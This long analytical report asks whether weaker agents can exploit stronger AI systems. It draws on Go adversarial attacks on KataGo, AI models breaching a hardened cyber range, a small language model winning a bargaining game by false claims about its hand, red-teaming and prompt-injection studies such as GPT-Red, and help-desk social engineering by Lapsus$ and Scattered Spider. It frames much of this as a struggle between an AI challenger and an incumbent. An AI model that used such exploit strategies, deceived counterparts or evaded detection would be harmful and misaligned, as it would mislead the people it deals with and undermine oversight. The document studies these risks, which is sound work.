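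Poker made these repairs easier than they would be in Go. Bet sizes differ only in amount, so a good response to one is a reasonable guide to similar bets. Libratus could also calculate near-equilibrium play after each new bet, and that play should hold up against any opponent who makes the bet. KataGo's developers have no such method for rings, so they can only train the network on examples and hope that it generalises correctly.

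Speed might not be an obstacle for a well-resourced incumbent. Each defensive round in the Go experiment took between 8 and 85 days of work for a single graphics processor. If 100 processors could share the work perfectly, a round would take about 2 to 20 hours.

The Go studies never tested a defence that responds to an attack in progress. The closest case was the adversary that beat the December 2023 network. It trained for months while KataGo's own training continued, and the team kept switching its opponent to newer versions of KataGo. The adversary kept up, but KataGo was not changing in response to it. Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training only afterwards, and its win rate then fell much faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair.

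*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points to one such defence, which computer-security researchers have studied for image classifiers. It records the queries a system receives and looks for suspicious runs of similar ones, so it works only if the attacker practises on the system being defended. The Go adversaries practised on private copies of KataGo, so the original could not have recorded their queries. If an incumbent kept its weights secret, a challenger would have to practise on the real system, and every failed attempt might help the incumbent find the flaw.

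This kind of repair helps much less against an attack that works the first time. Libratus could lose a few thousand hands to an unfamiliar bet and fix the problem overnight because the match continued. An incumbent would have to survive the first successful attack well enough to learn from it. A hurried repair could also introduce a new weakness. Wang and colleagues introduced one when they stopped KataGo from passing too early, and an incumbent under attack would have less time than they did to check for that.

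### Go in 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since these tests. The project released a strong new network on 22 March 2026 and a larger, stronger one on 8 April, both trained by an outside contributor with support from the company ZhiziGo. By early August it had also released transformer-based networks. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that these networks make the service's analysis much stronger at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but it does not mention rings.

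There appears to be no published attempt to train a new adversary against any of the 2026 networks. The newest network the FAR AI team targeted dates from May 2024. A larger series of KataGo networks appeared that month, but the team didn't test it because their modified software couldn't run it without further work.

The new networks are probably harder to attack than the ones in the table, but they are unlikely to be immune. In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". Transformers may help, as the mixed network's results suggest, but the one transformer program that faced a retrained adversary lost most of its games.

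Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, thinks people can now beat the best programs. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that in a livestream that August he advised playing like an idiot. He said researchers had used very weak programs to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do the same by playing chaotic moves that the AI passively follows until it collapses. He said this works even after giving the AI a nine-stone head start, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

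His description fits the ring attack, and Pelrine had already won a game at that handicap. But the report includes no game records and doesn't identify the programs or versions he had in mind. The report is good evidence that a top professional takes the exploit seriously, but not that the exploit still works on KataGo's newest networks.

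## How much cheaper is finding an exploit than building a strong system?

A challenger with limited resources can try to become as strong as the incumbent, or it can look for a flaw. The Go experiments allow a rough comparison of the computation these two approaches require, because the researchers recorded how much each attacker used and estimated how much had gone into KataGo.

### What the Go attacks cost

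The table counts computation in GPU-days. One GPU-day is a day's work by a single V100, an older Nvidia graphics processor. Each attacker's total includes the cost of any earlier attacker it started from. The first two rows use the estimates of Wang and colleagues, and the others come from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

| Attack | Attacker's GPU-days | Victim's GPU-days | Attacker's share | Win rate (victim's visits) |
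|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing exploit | 20.4 | at least 15,881 | 0.13% | 99.9% (no search) |
| Ring exploit | 2,223 | at least 15,881 | 14% | 97% (4,096) |
| Gift exploit, December 2023 network | 1,865 | 33,482 | 6% | 91% (512) |
| Larger-ring exploit, May 2024 network | 3,671 | 41,511 | 9% | 75% (4,096) |
| Fresh attack on the KataGo hardened over nine rounds | 1,401 | 28,296 | 5% | 81% (512) |
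| Ninth-round attack on the same program | 7,337 | 28,296 | 26% | 59% (4,096) |
| Ring exploit retrained against the transformer program | 2,632 | 563 | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The attacks on KataGo that took the least compute to train were also the easiest to counter with more search. The passing exploit stops working once KataGo searches a little, and the attacks trained with 5% and 6% of KataGo's training compute win less often when it searches a lot. The attacks that still won most of their games at 4,096 visits took between 9% and 26% of KataGo's training compute.

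These shares are approximate because volunteers' computers did much of KataGo's training and nobody logged the total compute. Wang and colleagues estimated a lower bound by scaling up the 6,730 GPU-days documented for an earlier stage in proportion to the amount of training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* later gave a figure of 21,681 GPU-days for the same network, which lowers the ring exploit's share from 14% to 10%.

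Gleave and colleagues open their write-up with an adversary that won 94 games out of 100 using 8% of KataGo's computation, though they later give the figure as 14%. The lower figure matches an earlier version of the same attacker. Against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, the attacker won 65% of its games after 750 GPU-days of training, 94% after 1,206 and 96% after 2,223. The last thousand GPU-days therefore added about two percentage points at that setting, although they probably mattered more against KataGo with deeper search.

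The transformer program is the exception, because attacking it took more than four times as much compute as building it. Most of that compute went into the original ring adversary, but even the retraining took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to build the program. The low shares elsewhere in the table are therefore due in large part to how much compute KataGo took to build.

### What the shares leave out

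The attackers got KataGo's network, its published older versions and its training code for free. The code was valuable because, according to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's improvements made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than it had been for the earlier program ELF OpenGo.

The 14% figure applies only to a challenger that can get hold of the incumbent, or something close enough to it. If an attacker had to build its own KataGo to practise on, and the copy took as much computation as the original, the exploit would take another 14% on top of that. The copy would already be as strong as the target, so the attacker would hardly need the exploit.

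Practice also takes more computation when the target takes more computation to run. The ring adversary trained on about a million games, under 2% of the 56.6 million used to train KataGo. But its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's, because it included running the adversary's opponents, and the later ones searched heavily on every move. A challenger might not have enough computation for a million practice contests against a much larger incumbent.

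The table mostly lists searches that worked. Neither paper gives a full account of what the researchers spent on attempts that failed, though *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes several. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight used a combined 1,474 GPU-days and got stuck. In round four, the team thinks it wasted about 420 GPU-days on a poor choice of practice opponents. The team gave up on another attacker, which started from a copy of KataGo's network, after it made no progress in 50 million training steps.

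It is hard to know when to give up on finding an exploit, because an attempt that is about to succeed can look just like one that never will. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The figures also leave out human effort. While training the gift attacker, the team noticed it dragging games out to the move limit, possibly because they would then be scored early in its favour. They began counting such games as losses and, when that didn't stop it, as worse than losses. A challenger would need someone or something to notice problems like this.

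All of this means that finding an exploit takes more resources than the table suggests, but an attacker built from an existing one needs much less new training. The larger-ring attacker began as a copy of an earlier ring attacker and needed only 293 GPU-days of new training, about 0.7% of the compute used to train its victim.

### When an exploit beats catching up

Let c be the cost of one search for an exploit, p the chance that the search ends in a win, and C the cost of parity, meaning a system as strong as the opponent's. If a challenger can keep trying and its attempts are independent, it needs 1/p searches on average. Looking for an exploit is then the cheaper route when

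c / p < C

which is the same as p > c / C. The attacker's share in the table is therefore also a break-even chance, if parity costs what the victim cost. A search that costs 14% of parity is worth running if it has more than a 14% chance of success.

For the ring exploit, dividing 14% by its 97% win rate gives 14.4%, so the exploit takes about a seventh as much compute as reaching parity. This estimate favors the exploit, because it assumes that every such search would find one as good. If only one search in twenty succeeded, the expected compute would be 14% divided by 0.05, or 280% of what parity takes, and the challenger would do far better to build a stronger system.

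The passing exploit would be worth pursuing even at those odds. With one success in twenty attempts, finding it would take an expected 2.6% of the resources needed to build a system as strong as its opponent. But it beats only an opponent that barely searches, and an incumbent with that sort of flaw has probably found it already.

Matching the victim's strength would probably take less compute than the victim's own training did, because methods improve. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after 513 GPU-days of training, less than a quarter of the compute used for the ring exploit. OpenAI's second Dota agent beat OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the compute. If matching KataGo took a fifth of the compute originally used to train it, the ring exploit's break-even chance would rise from 14% to 70%.

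Other considerations favour the exploit. A challenger that matches the incumbent's strength has only an even chance of winning a game of Go, so accounting for this would halve the break-even figures. The incumbent may also keep improving while the challenger catches up. KataGo's accumulated training, for example, nearly doubled between June 2022 and May 2024.

The rule also doesn't hold if the challenger gets only one attempt. A cheap search with a 5% chance of success will most likely fail, and the money saved can't buy a second attempt. The challenger should instead choose the route most likely to succeed among those it can afford, even if the cost per expected success is higher.

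### Software in 2026

The strongest models can now find flaws in software with very little effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run.

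AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network used in the test. The models started on a machine connected to it but had no account on its Windows systems, and they had to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research division. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

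The test was easier than a real intrusion. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. A Windows feature that guards stored passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. But Zorz notes that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

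Like the Go figures, the $168 excludes a large cost, in this case that of training the model that did the searching. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network. When the chance of success, p, is close to zero, the expected cost, c / p, is very large even if each attempt costs little. A challenger that is weaker overall may therefore also be too weak to find exploits, at least for flaws of this kind. The ring adversary avoided this problem because learning to beat KataGo required little general skill at Go.

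Success rates between these extremes are common. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an attack on an easier network in three of ten attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes the company's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges.

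A target that withstands one attempt may withstand them all, so the 39% success rate doesn't necessarily mean about 2.6 attempts per success.

Defenders are also using AI to find flaws, and they are fixing many more than before. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Yet experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

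Three weeks later the NCSC did report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were using cheap, openly available models against organisations that had neglected basic security. These attacks depended on slow repair rather than the discovery of new flaws, so an incumbent that fixes its known flaws promptly would not be open to them.

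### Who gains when both sides can search?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI currently helps attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He builds on security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical, whereas a company's security team may also have to persuade colleagues to accept a repair that interrupts their work. This is a good reason to worry about companies, but an incumbent AI that controlled its own systems would have fewer people to persuade.

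The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go are also evidence against a simple advantage for the attacker. The attackers used 5,114 GPU-days in total and the defenders 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. At that ratio, if a challenger had a tenth of the incumbent's computing power and had to find a new attack after each repair, finding each attack would take about 180 times as long as repairing the flaw.

But repairs took little compute only because the defender already had an attack to train on. A defender that wants to fix its flaws before anyone exploits them also has to spend compute on finding the attacks. Including those attacks, hardening KataGo took 4,391 GPU-days on top of the compute used to train the original ring adversary. One new attacker, which also started from that adversary, needed another 211 GPU-days, about a twentieth as much, to beat the hardened program in most games at 512 visits.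 The attack mostly failed when KataGo searched more deeply.

Repairs also don't steadily increase the compute needed to find the next exploit. Wang and colleagues spent 1,155 GPU-days retraining their adversary against the first repaired KataGo, and thought it plausible that enough repairs could make the program take too much compute to exploit. But the larger-ring attacker later did better against a more heavily repaired network, with a quarter as much retraining.

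A simple model shows how far extra computing power might help. Suppose the incumbent has 20 flaws, all equally hard to find, and the challenger's search has a 20% chance of finding each one. The incumbent searches first and repairs whatever it finds. If it has the same computing power as the challenger, it misses a given flaw 80% of the time, so each flaw has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance of surviving and being found by the challenger. The challenger then has a 97% chance of finding at least one unrepaired flaw.

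If the incumbent has ten times the computing power, it misses a given flaw with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the challenger's chance drops to 35%. With twenty times the computing power, the challenger's chance drops below 5%. If there are 200 flaws instead of 20, the challenger's chance is 99% at a tenfold disadvantage but below 5% at a thirtyfold one. So in this model, a large enough lead in computing power protects the incumbent even when there are many flaws.

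The incumbent would probably also get new search tools first. In 2025 AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the best ones by six to ten months on cyber tasks. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the best models' latest jumps in ability. Even a lead of a few months would let an incumbent use each new tool to search its own system for exploits before a challenger had anything as good.

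The model's weakest assumption is that more searching of the same kind eventually finds every flaw. KataGo's self-play ran for 56.6 million games without fixing the ring flaw, which an adversary using a different search method found in about a million games. An incumbent with far more computing power than a challenger would still be exposed if all its searches missed the same flaw, and a different search method would then help the challenger more than extra computing power.

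## Do weaker language-model agents exploit stronger ones?

Most of the exploits described so far come from games where the attacker can only make legal moves. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also negotiate, mislead and do office work, which makes them more like an AI that might hold power. A few experiments have set small language models against larger ones.

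### A small model in a bargaining game

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters, to bargain with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion. They trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and kept GPT-OSS-120B's parameters frozen, as KataGo's had been.

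The two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each gets a different private hand: rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players each send one message, then request coins at the same moment. Each receives

coins = 10 × own request / max(10, total requests)

If the requests add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise they share the coins in proportion to their requests. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

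Two honest players do best by giving all ten coins to whoever values them more. That player scores 100 and the other scores nothing, so each averages 50 a round if each gets the better hand half the time. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5. If only one does, the greedy player averages 52.5 and the honest one 25.

Qwen did badly at first, but after roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their scores widened. Qwen sometimes made false claims about whose hand was better, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted them. In one exchange, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about arithmetic and did not consider that Qwen might be deceiving it.

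The result held on average over three training runs, each taking about 56 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The team also trained an agent against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model available only through a paid service. The same pattern appeared after about 150 steps, but in only one run, which cost about $300 in fees on top of the processor time. The team set both OpenAI models to low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might have protected them.

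These results are weaker evidence for a challenger than they look, because under the game's rules a player who always asks for all ten coins can't end up behind on average against any opponent. The experiment therefore can't meet the final part of the three-way test, which requires an ordinary player to beat the exploiter. GPT-OSS-120B's mistake was to keep making concessions without getting any in return.

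Playing greedily also earns very little more here than cooperating honestly, only 2.5 points a round in the worked example. It mostly hurts the other player. That harm would still matter in a struggle for power, where a challenger may care more about weakening the incumbent than about its own score.

### Agents that reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then trained other agents with a method that accounts for how one player's actions affect what the other learns. These agents learned to cooperate with cooperative players and to punish greedy ones. The team then froze them and trained a new agent against them. The new agent couldn't exploit them and learned to cooperate instead.

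Reciprocity gave agents good but incomplete protection. Against agents that had already learned to be greedy, reciprocating agents averaged 26.2 points to their opponents' 30.0, while agents trained to cooperate with everyone averaged 17.5 to their opponents' 50.6. The training method failed in two of the eight runs, producing greedy agents.

The reciprocating agents were also built on Qwen-2.5-7B, a far smaller model than GPT-OSS-120B, yet they were much harder to exploit in this game because they had trained for the situation. But reciprocity works by making cooperation the other side's best option. An incumbent and a challenger that each want sole control would have much less to cooperate over.

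Small models can also catch up through skill rather than by exploiting an opponent's flaws. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained to negotiate captured more than twice as much of the gains from a deal as frontier models such as GPT-5.4. It also kept its advantage against stronger negotiators that it hadn't met in training. An exploit specific to one opponent would probably not have worked so well against others.

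Such training has limits. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned a simple board game well enough to draw all 16 games against one of the lighter frontier models. Before training, it had forfeited most of its games through illegal or unreadable moves. The trained model still lost 84 games to stronger frontier models.

### Are stronger models harder to exploit?

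GPT-OSS-120B was also exploited in a study of rock-paper-scissors. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models, all playing 300-round games against simple programs, or bots. Some bots were adaptive, meaning they looked for patterns in an opponent's moves, predicted the next one and played whatever beat it.

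The two hardest adaptive bots exploited both people and GPT-OSS-120B, so both won less often than they would have by choosing at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did only slightly better than random play, although a player who worked out how a bot made its predictions could have beaten it almost every time.

The team fitted short programs to each player's choices to look for an explanation of the difference. The programs that best described people and GPT-OSS-120B tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. Those for the other models also tracked which moves tended to follow others. GPT-OSS-120B's win rate against the simpler bots fell as the games went on, possibly because it handled a long record of play badly.

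These bots have much less general ability than any language model, yet they learned their target's habits during the contest, without a private copy to practise on. However, they were looking for one kind of flaw in a game with three moves, and they needed up to 300 rounds in which losing did them very little harm.

A broader study by Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that greater ability usually protects a model. It tested more than 600 pairs of language models, in which an attacker tried to get a target to answer harmful requests it was supposed to refuse, and measured ability with a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Attacks often succeeded when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, but the success rate fell sharply once the target was more capable.

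Four of Meta's early Llama models were much harder to break than their ability predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. Like the reciprocating agents, these models show that preparation can matter more than general ability.

The attackers in this study could revise an attack over as many as 25 attempts, but none had trained against its target. Qwen had trained against GPT-OSS-120B for dozens of hours. Together, the two results most likely mean that a weaker model does badly when it must improvise and may do much better if it can practise on a frozen target. Nobody has tested this directly by putting the same weak attacker in both conditions.

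### Late-2026 models

Newer models have replaced all the ones tested in these experiments, and no published study appears to have repeated the bargaining experiment on a current model. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) is the closest recent test. It covers Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three openly available models. None of the first three is its maker's strongest model.

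Foster used matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In one version, the first player won eight times the basic prize for matching on a particular option. That player's equilibrium policy is still to choose each option half the time, because anything more predictable helps the opponent. But with reasoning switched on, all six models chose the big-prize option between 95% and 99.7% of the time. People in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

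An opponent who knew this could choose the other option every time, which even a one-line program could do. The opponent would earn between 1.95 and 2 times the basic prize per game, at least 30% more than the 1.5 expected at equilibrium. Foster also gave the models a random-number generator. It helped them follow probabilities that someone else had chosen, but most remained exploitable when they chose their own strategy.

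However, the models could not respond to being exploited, because each decision took place in a new conversation with no record of earlier games. The instructions also did not tell them to earn as much as possible. In the rock-paper-scissors study, models could react, and the stronger ones avoided being exploited. Even so, Foster's results make it hard to argue that newer models no longer have simple, predictable habits.

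### How an average hides a blind spot

Language models can also perform well on average but badly in the worst case. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested three frontier models, each as attacker and as defender. The defender had a task such as reviewing expenses or answering customers, and the attacker tried to make it break a rule. Each of the nine pairings fought five battles in each of 21 scenarios, with up to 15 attempts per battle. Attackers won 108 of the 945 battles, or 11%.

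The table gives the attackers' wins against each defender, overall and in the two scenarios with the clearest differences. The team repeated both scenarios with more battles.

| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 scenarios | 25 of 315 (7.9%) | 30 of 315 (9.5%) | 53 of 315 (16.8%) |
| Protecting a secret, first battles | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
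| Protecting a secret, repeated | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Judging a research paper, first battles | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Judging a research paper, repeated | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Opus had the lowest overall failure rate, yet it failed 60% of its first battles over the secret. The overall rate is an average of 21 equally weighted scenarios, so this one added less than three percentage points, and even a scenario that Opus failed every time would have added less than five. Opus's average was low because it had no recorded failures in 14 of the other scenarios.

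If Opus fails 7.9% of battles, an attacker who fights three independent battles has about a 22% chance of winning at least one. If the attacker knows about the weak scenario and Opus fails half the time there, as in the repeated test, the chance is 87.5%.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain. The overall difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 is small enough to be chance. When Jain and colleagues applied a broader definition of failure, Opus's total rose from 25 to 48 and GPT-5.4's only from 30 to 34, so GPT-5.4 came out ahead. *Alpha-Kitten* reports that rankings in its card game also depended on the test. One training method produced the best agent against four outside opponents, including two language models, but one of the weakest against other trained agents.

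The secret-keeping scenario also gives some direct support to the idea that a weaker agent can exploit a stronger one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three models, won 13 of its 20 repeated battles against Opus, exactly as many as Opus won against a copy of itself. GPT-5.4, a newer model than Gemini, won only four. A less capable attacker can apparently find a large enough vulnerability about as well as a more capable one. However, 20 battles per pairing is a small sample, and an attacker's reluctance to attack can lower its score.

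Success depended heavily on what each side remembered. In a separate test, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could look back on their earlier attempts and none when they couldn't. The defenders normally started afresh at each attempt. When they could remember earlier attempts, as an incumbent presumably would, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%.

Practising on a different model helped much less. When the team replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against other models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A challenger that could practise only on a weaker stand-in would be in the same position as one that practised on Gemini to attack GPT-5.4.

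### Attackers and defenders that improve together

The defenders in that study stayed fixed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained attackers and defenders against each other. GPT-Red is a model trained to hijack AI agents through material they read while working. To make it, OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a commercial model.

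In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defenders learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as it found another. Later versions of the attacker beat earlier defenders more often, and the defenders became more resistant to attacks they had not trained on. An attacker trained against fixed opponents did well mainly against those opponents, much like the adversaries in Go.

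The attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks when it faced a single defender, but when it faced nine different ones, it learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. The attacks it found against one defender often failed against the other eight.

GPT-Red found successful attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one exercise outside the training data, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 did worse in some other tests, resisting between just over half and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

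The 4% figure may also make GPT-5.6 look more robust than it is. GPT-Red could try attacks on it during the exercise, but it had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. As in Go, an attacker trained against the finished model might do much better.

GPT-Red was not a weak challenger either. Its starting point and training budget make it more like the exploiter agents an incumbent could train against itself.

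## How do poorly resourced intruders get into well-defended organisations?

GPT-Red had a large company's computing power behind it. Outside the laboratory, small groups with far less money than their targets have broken into some very large organisations. Several of their members were teenagers. Unlike a frozen Go program, these targets could notice and respond to an attack. The intruders usually got in by deceiving someone who already had access.

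### Twitter, July 2020

On 15 July 2020 intruders took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other public figures. They used the accounts to ask for bitcoin, promising to send back double. Their leader was 17, according to the National Law Review's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Report on Recent Twitter Hack* (2020).

*Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020) summarises the findings of New York's financial regulator on how intruders got into Twitter. They phoned employees, claimed to work in Twitter's IT department, and persuaded four of them to give up their login details. Twitter used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. To get past it, the intruders sent employees to a fake login page and entered the stolen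 passwords on the real one. This triggered a request for the employees to confirm the login, and some of them did.

Some of the employees the intruders fooled could not change other people's accounts. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that the intruders used these employees' logins to learn how the company worked, then went after employees who had the account-support tools. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36.

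Twitter responded within hours. Some employees who had received suspicious calls reported them, and according to CPO Magazine, the company had cut off the intruders' remote access by 8:41 that evening. Within two days, it had restored most of the accounts it had locked as a precaution. The scam brought in just over $118,000, and several cryptocurrency companies blocked further payments.

Twitter was rich, but the regulator did not think it was well defended. It had no chief information security officer, and its monitoring and controls on employees' access were inadequate. The breach is therefore weaker evidence about well-defended organisations than the famous names involved suggest.

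### Lapsus$, 2021–22

The group Lapsus$ is a better test, because it got into companies with much stronger security. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes some of its victims as among the best-resourced and best-defended companies in the world. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mostly in Britain and Brazil, and some were juveniles. The Board also studied several similar groups, because investigators often could not tell which group had carried out an attack.

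These groups mostly used tools that other people had written. The software flaws they exploited were well known and already had fixes. The Board found no case in which they used a new flaw.

Lapsus$ used many methods to gain employees' access to company systems. Its members phoned support desks, posing as staff who needed a password reset, and had often learned the answers to the security questions beforehand. They sent employees repeated login requests, sometimes late at night, until somebody approved one. The group also advertised for insiders, offering up to $20,000 a week to people at phone companies who would move a customer's number to a SIM card it controlled. It would then receive any login codes texted to that number.

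The intruders also got in through suppliers. In January 2022 they compromised the computer of a customer-support contractor who worked for an outsourcing firm that served a technology provider. This gave them access to some of the provider's internal tools. Their real targets were the provider's customers, who might never have heard of the outsourcing firm.

The damage varied widely. Lapsus$ copied and published about 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 projects at one technology company. An attack on Brazil's health ministry in December 2021 disabled systems that issued vaccination certificates, and the Board reports that the attack deleted the country's Covid vaccination records.

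But Lapsus$ failed when it tried to take over phone accounts belonging to staff of the FBI and the US Defense Department, because those accounts had extra protections. Organisations coped best when they confirmed logins through an app or a physical token instead of a text message, and when they spotted unusual account activity quickly. In at least one case, intruders announced a break-in while they were still copying data, and the victim interrupted them.

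Most of the organisations were not ready for this kind of attack, but the Board found that most could change their security quickly afterwards. So the same attack might not have worked twice.

### Marks & Spencer, April 2025

The British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) had prepared for an attack. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that it had tripled its security team to 80 people over two or three years and doubled its security spending. It had also rehearsed its response.

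The intruders got into M&S on 17 April by impersonating a specific person whose details they had. Their method also involved another company. M&S noticed them two days later. Once inside, they could move around more easily because M&S's old and new systems depended on each other.

M&S then shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack. The company said more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack, and the shops stayed open. But online shopping stopped for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025), and Norman put the lost profit at about £10 million a week. The intruders also took customers' contact details, dates of birth and order histories, according to Candid.Technology's *M&S confirms April cyberattack was ransomware*. Norman would not say whether M&S had paid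 a ransom.

The attack was expensive, but M&S survived it comfortably. Its *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show that profit before one-off items fell from £881 million to £671 million, even with £100 million of insurance money. M&S counted another £131 million of attack costs separately. In the second half of the year, profit was 4.1% higher than a year earlier.

In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on the retailers M&S, the Co-op and Harrods. Krebs (2025) reports in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* that investigators had linked the attacks to Scattered Spider, a loose group known for deceiving IT help desks by posing as employees.

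The intruders may not have been as poorly resourced as their ages suggest. Norman believed that they had worked with DragonForce, a ransomware operation that M&S thought was based in Asia. The groups that the Cyber Safety Review Board studied could buy stolen logins from specialist brokers. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that Scattered Spider's victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. A teenager can compete with a large company's security team partly because a criminal market supplies what the teenager lacks. An AI challenger might have no such market to buy from, particularly if the incumbent watched for one.

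### One way in is enough

Norman told MPs that about 50,000 people worked on M&S's systems, including contractors, and that an attacker "has only to be lucky once". M&S had to protect all of them because the intruders could pick whichever target looked easiest.

A large staff helps an intruder most when failed attempts have no consequences. If one employee in a hundred would fall for a particular phone call, an intruder who can safely call 500 of them has a better than 99% chance of fooling at least one. But if 5% of failed calls raise an alarm that ends the attempt, the chance drops to about 17%, however many employees are left to call. A larger staff also means more people who might report something odd, as some of Twitter's employees did.

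After the intruder gets in, the odds begin to favour the defender, because the intruder has to avoid discovery at every further step. If reaching something valuable takes ten steps, each with a 20% chance of discovery, the intruder gets through all ten unnoticed only about 11% of the time. This is why Norman advised companies to assume that someone can get in and to concentrate on limiting how far they can go. The defender can still notice too late. M&S took only two days to notice the intrusion, but by then it already faced months of rebuilding.

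These intruders got in by exploiting procedures that companies need, without being better engineers than the defenders. A help desk has to be able to let in an employee who has lost a password or phone and can't prove who they are in the usual way. Trusting a caller who knows the right details is nearly always correct, but the intruder creates the rare case in which it is wrong. KataGo's way of judging groups of stones is similarly correct in nearly every natural game.

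Deceiving help desks also transfers between targets far better than the Go exploits did. The ring adversary won only about 6% of its games against a program it had not trained on. An intruder who has deceived one help desk can use much the same story on another, because companies tend to have similar procedures and often share suppliers, and each call gives the intruder practice for the next. A challenger would have much less to practise on if the incumbent were unlike any other system.

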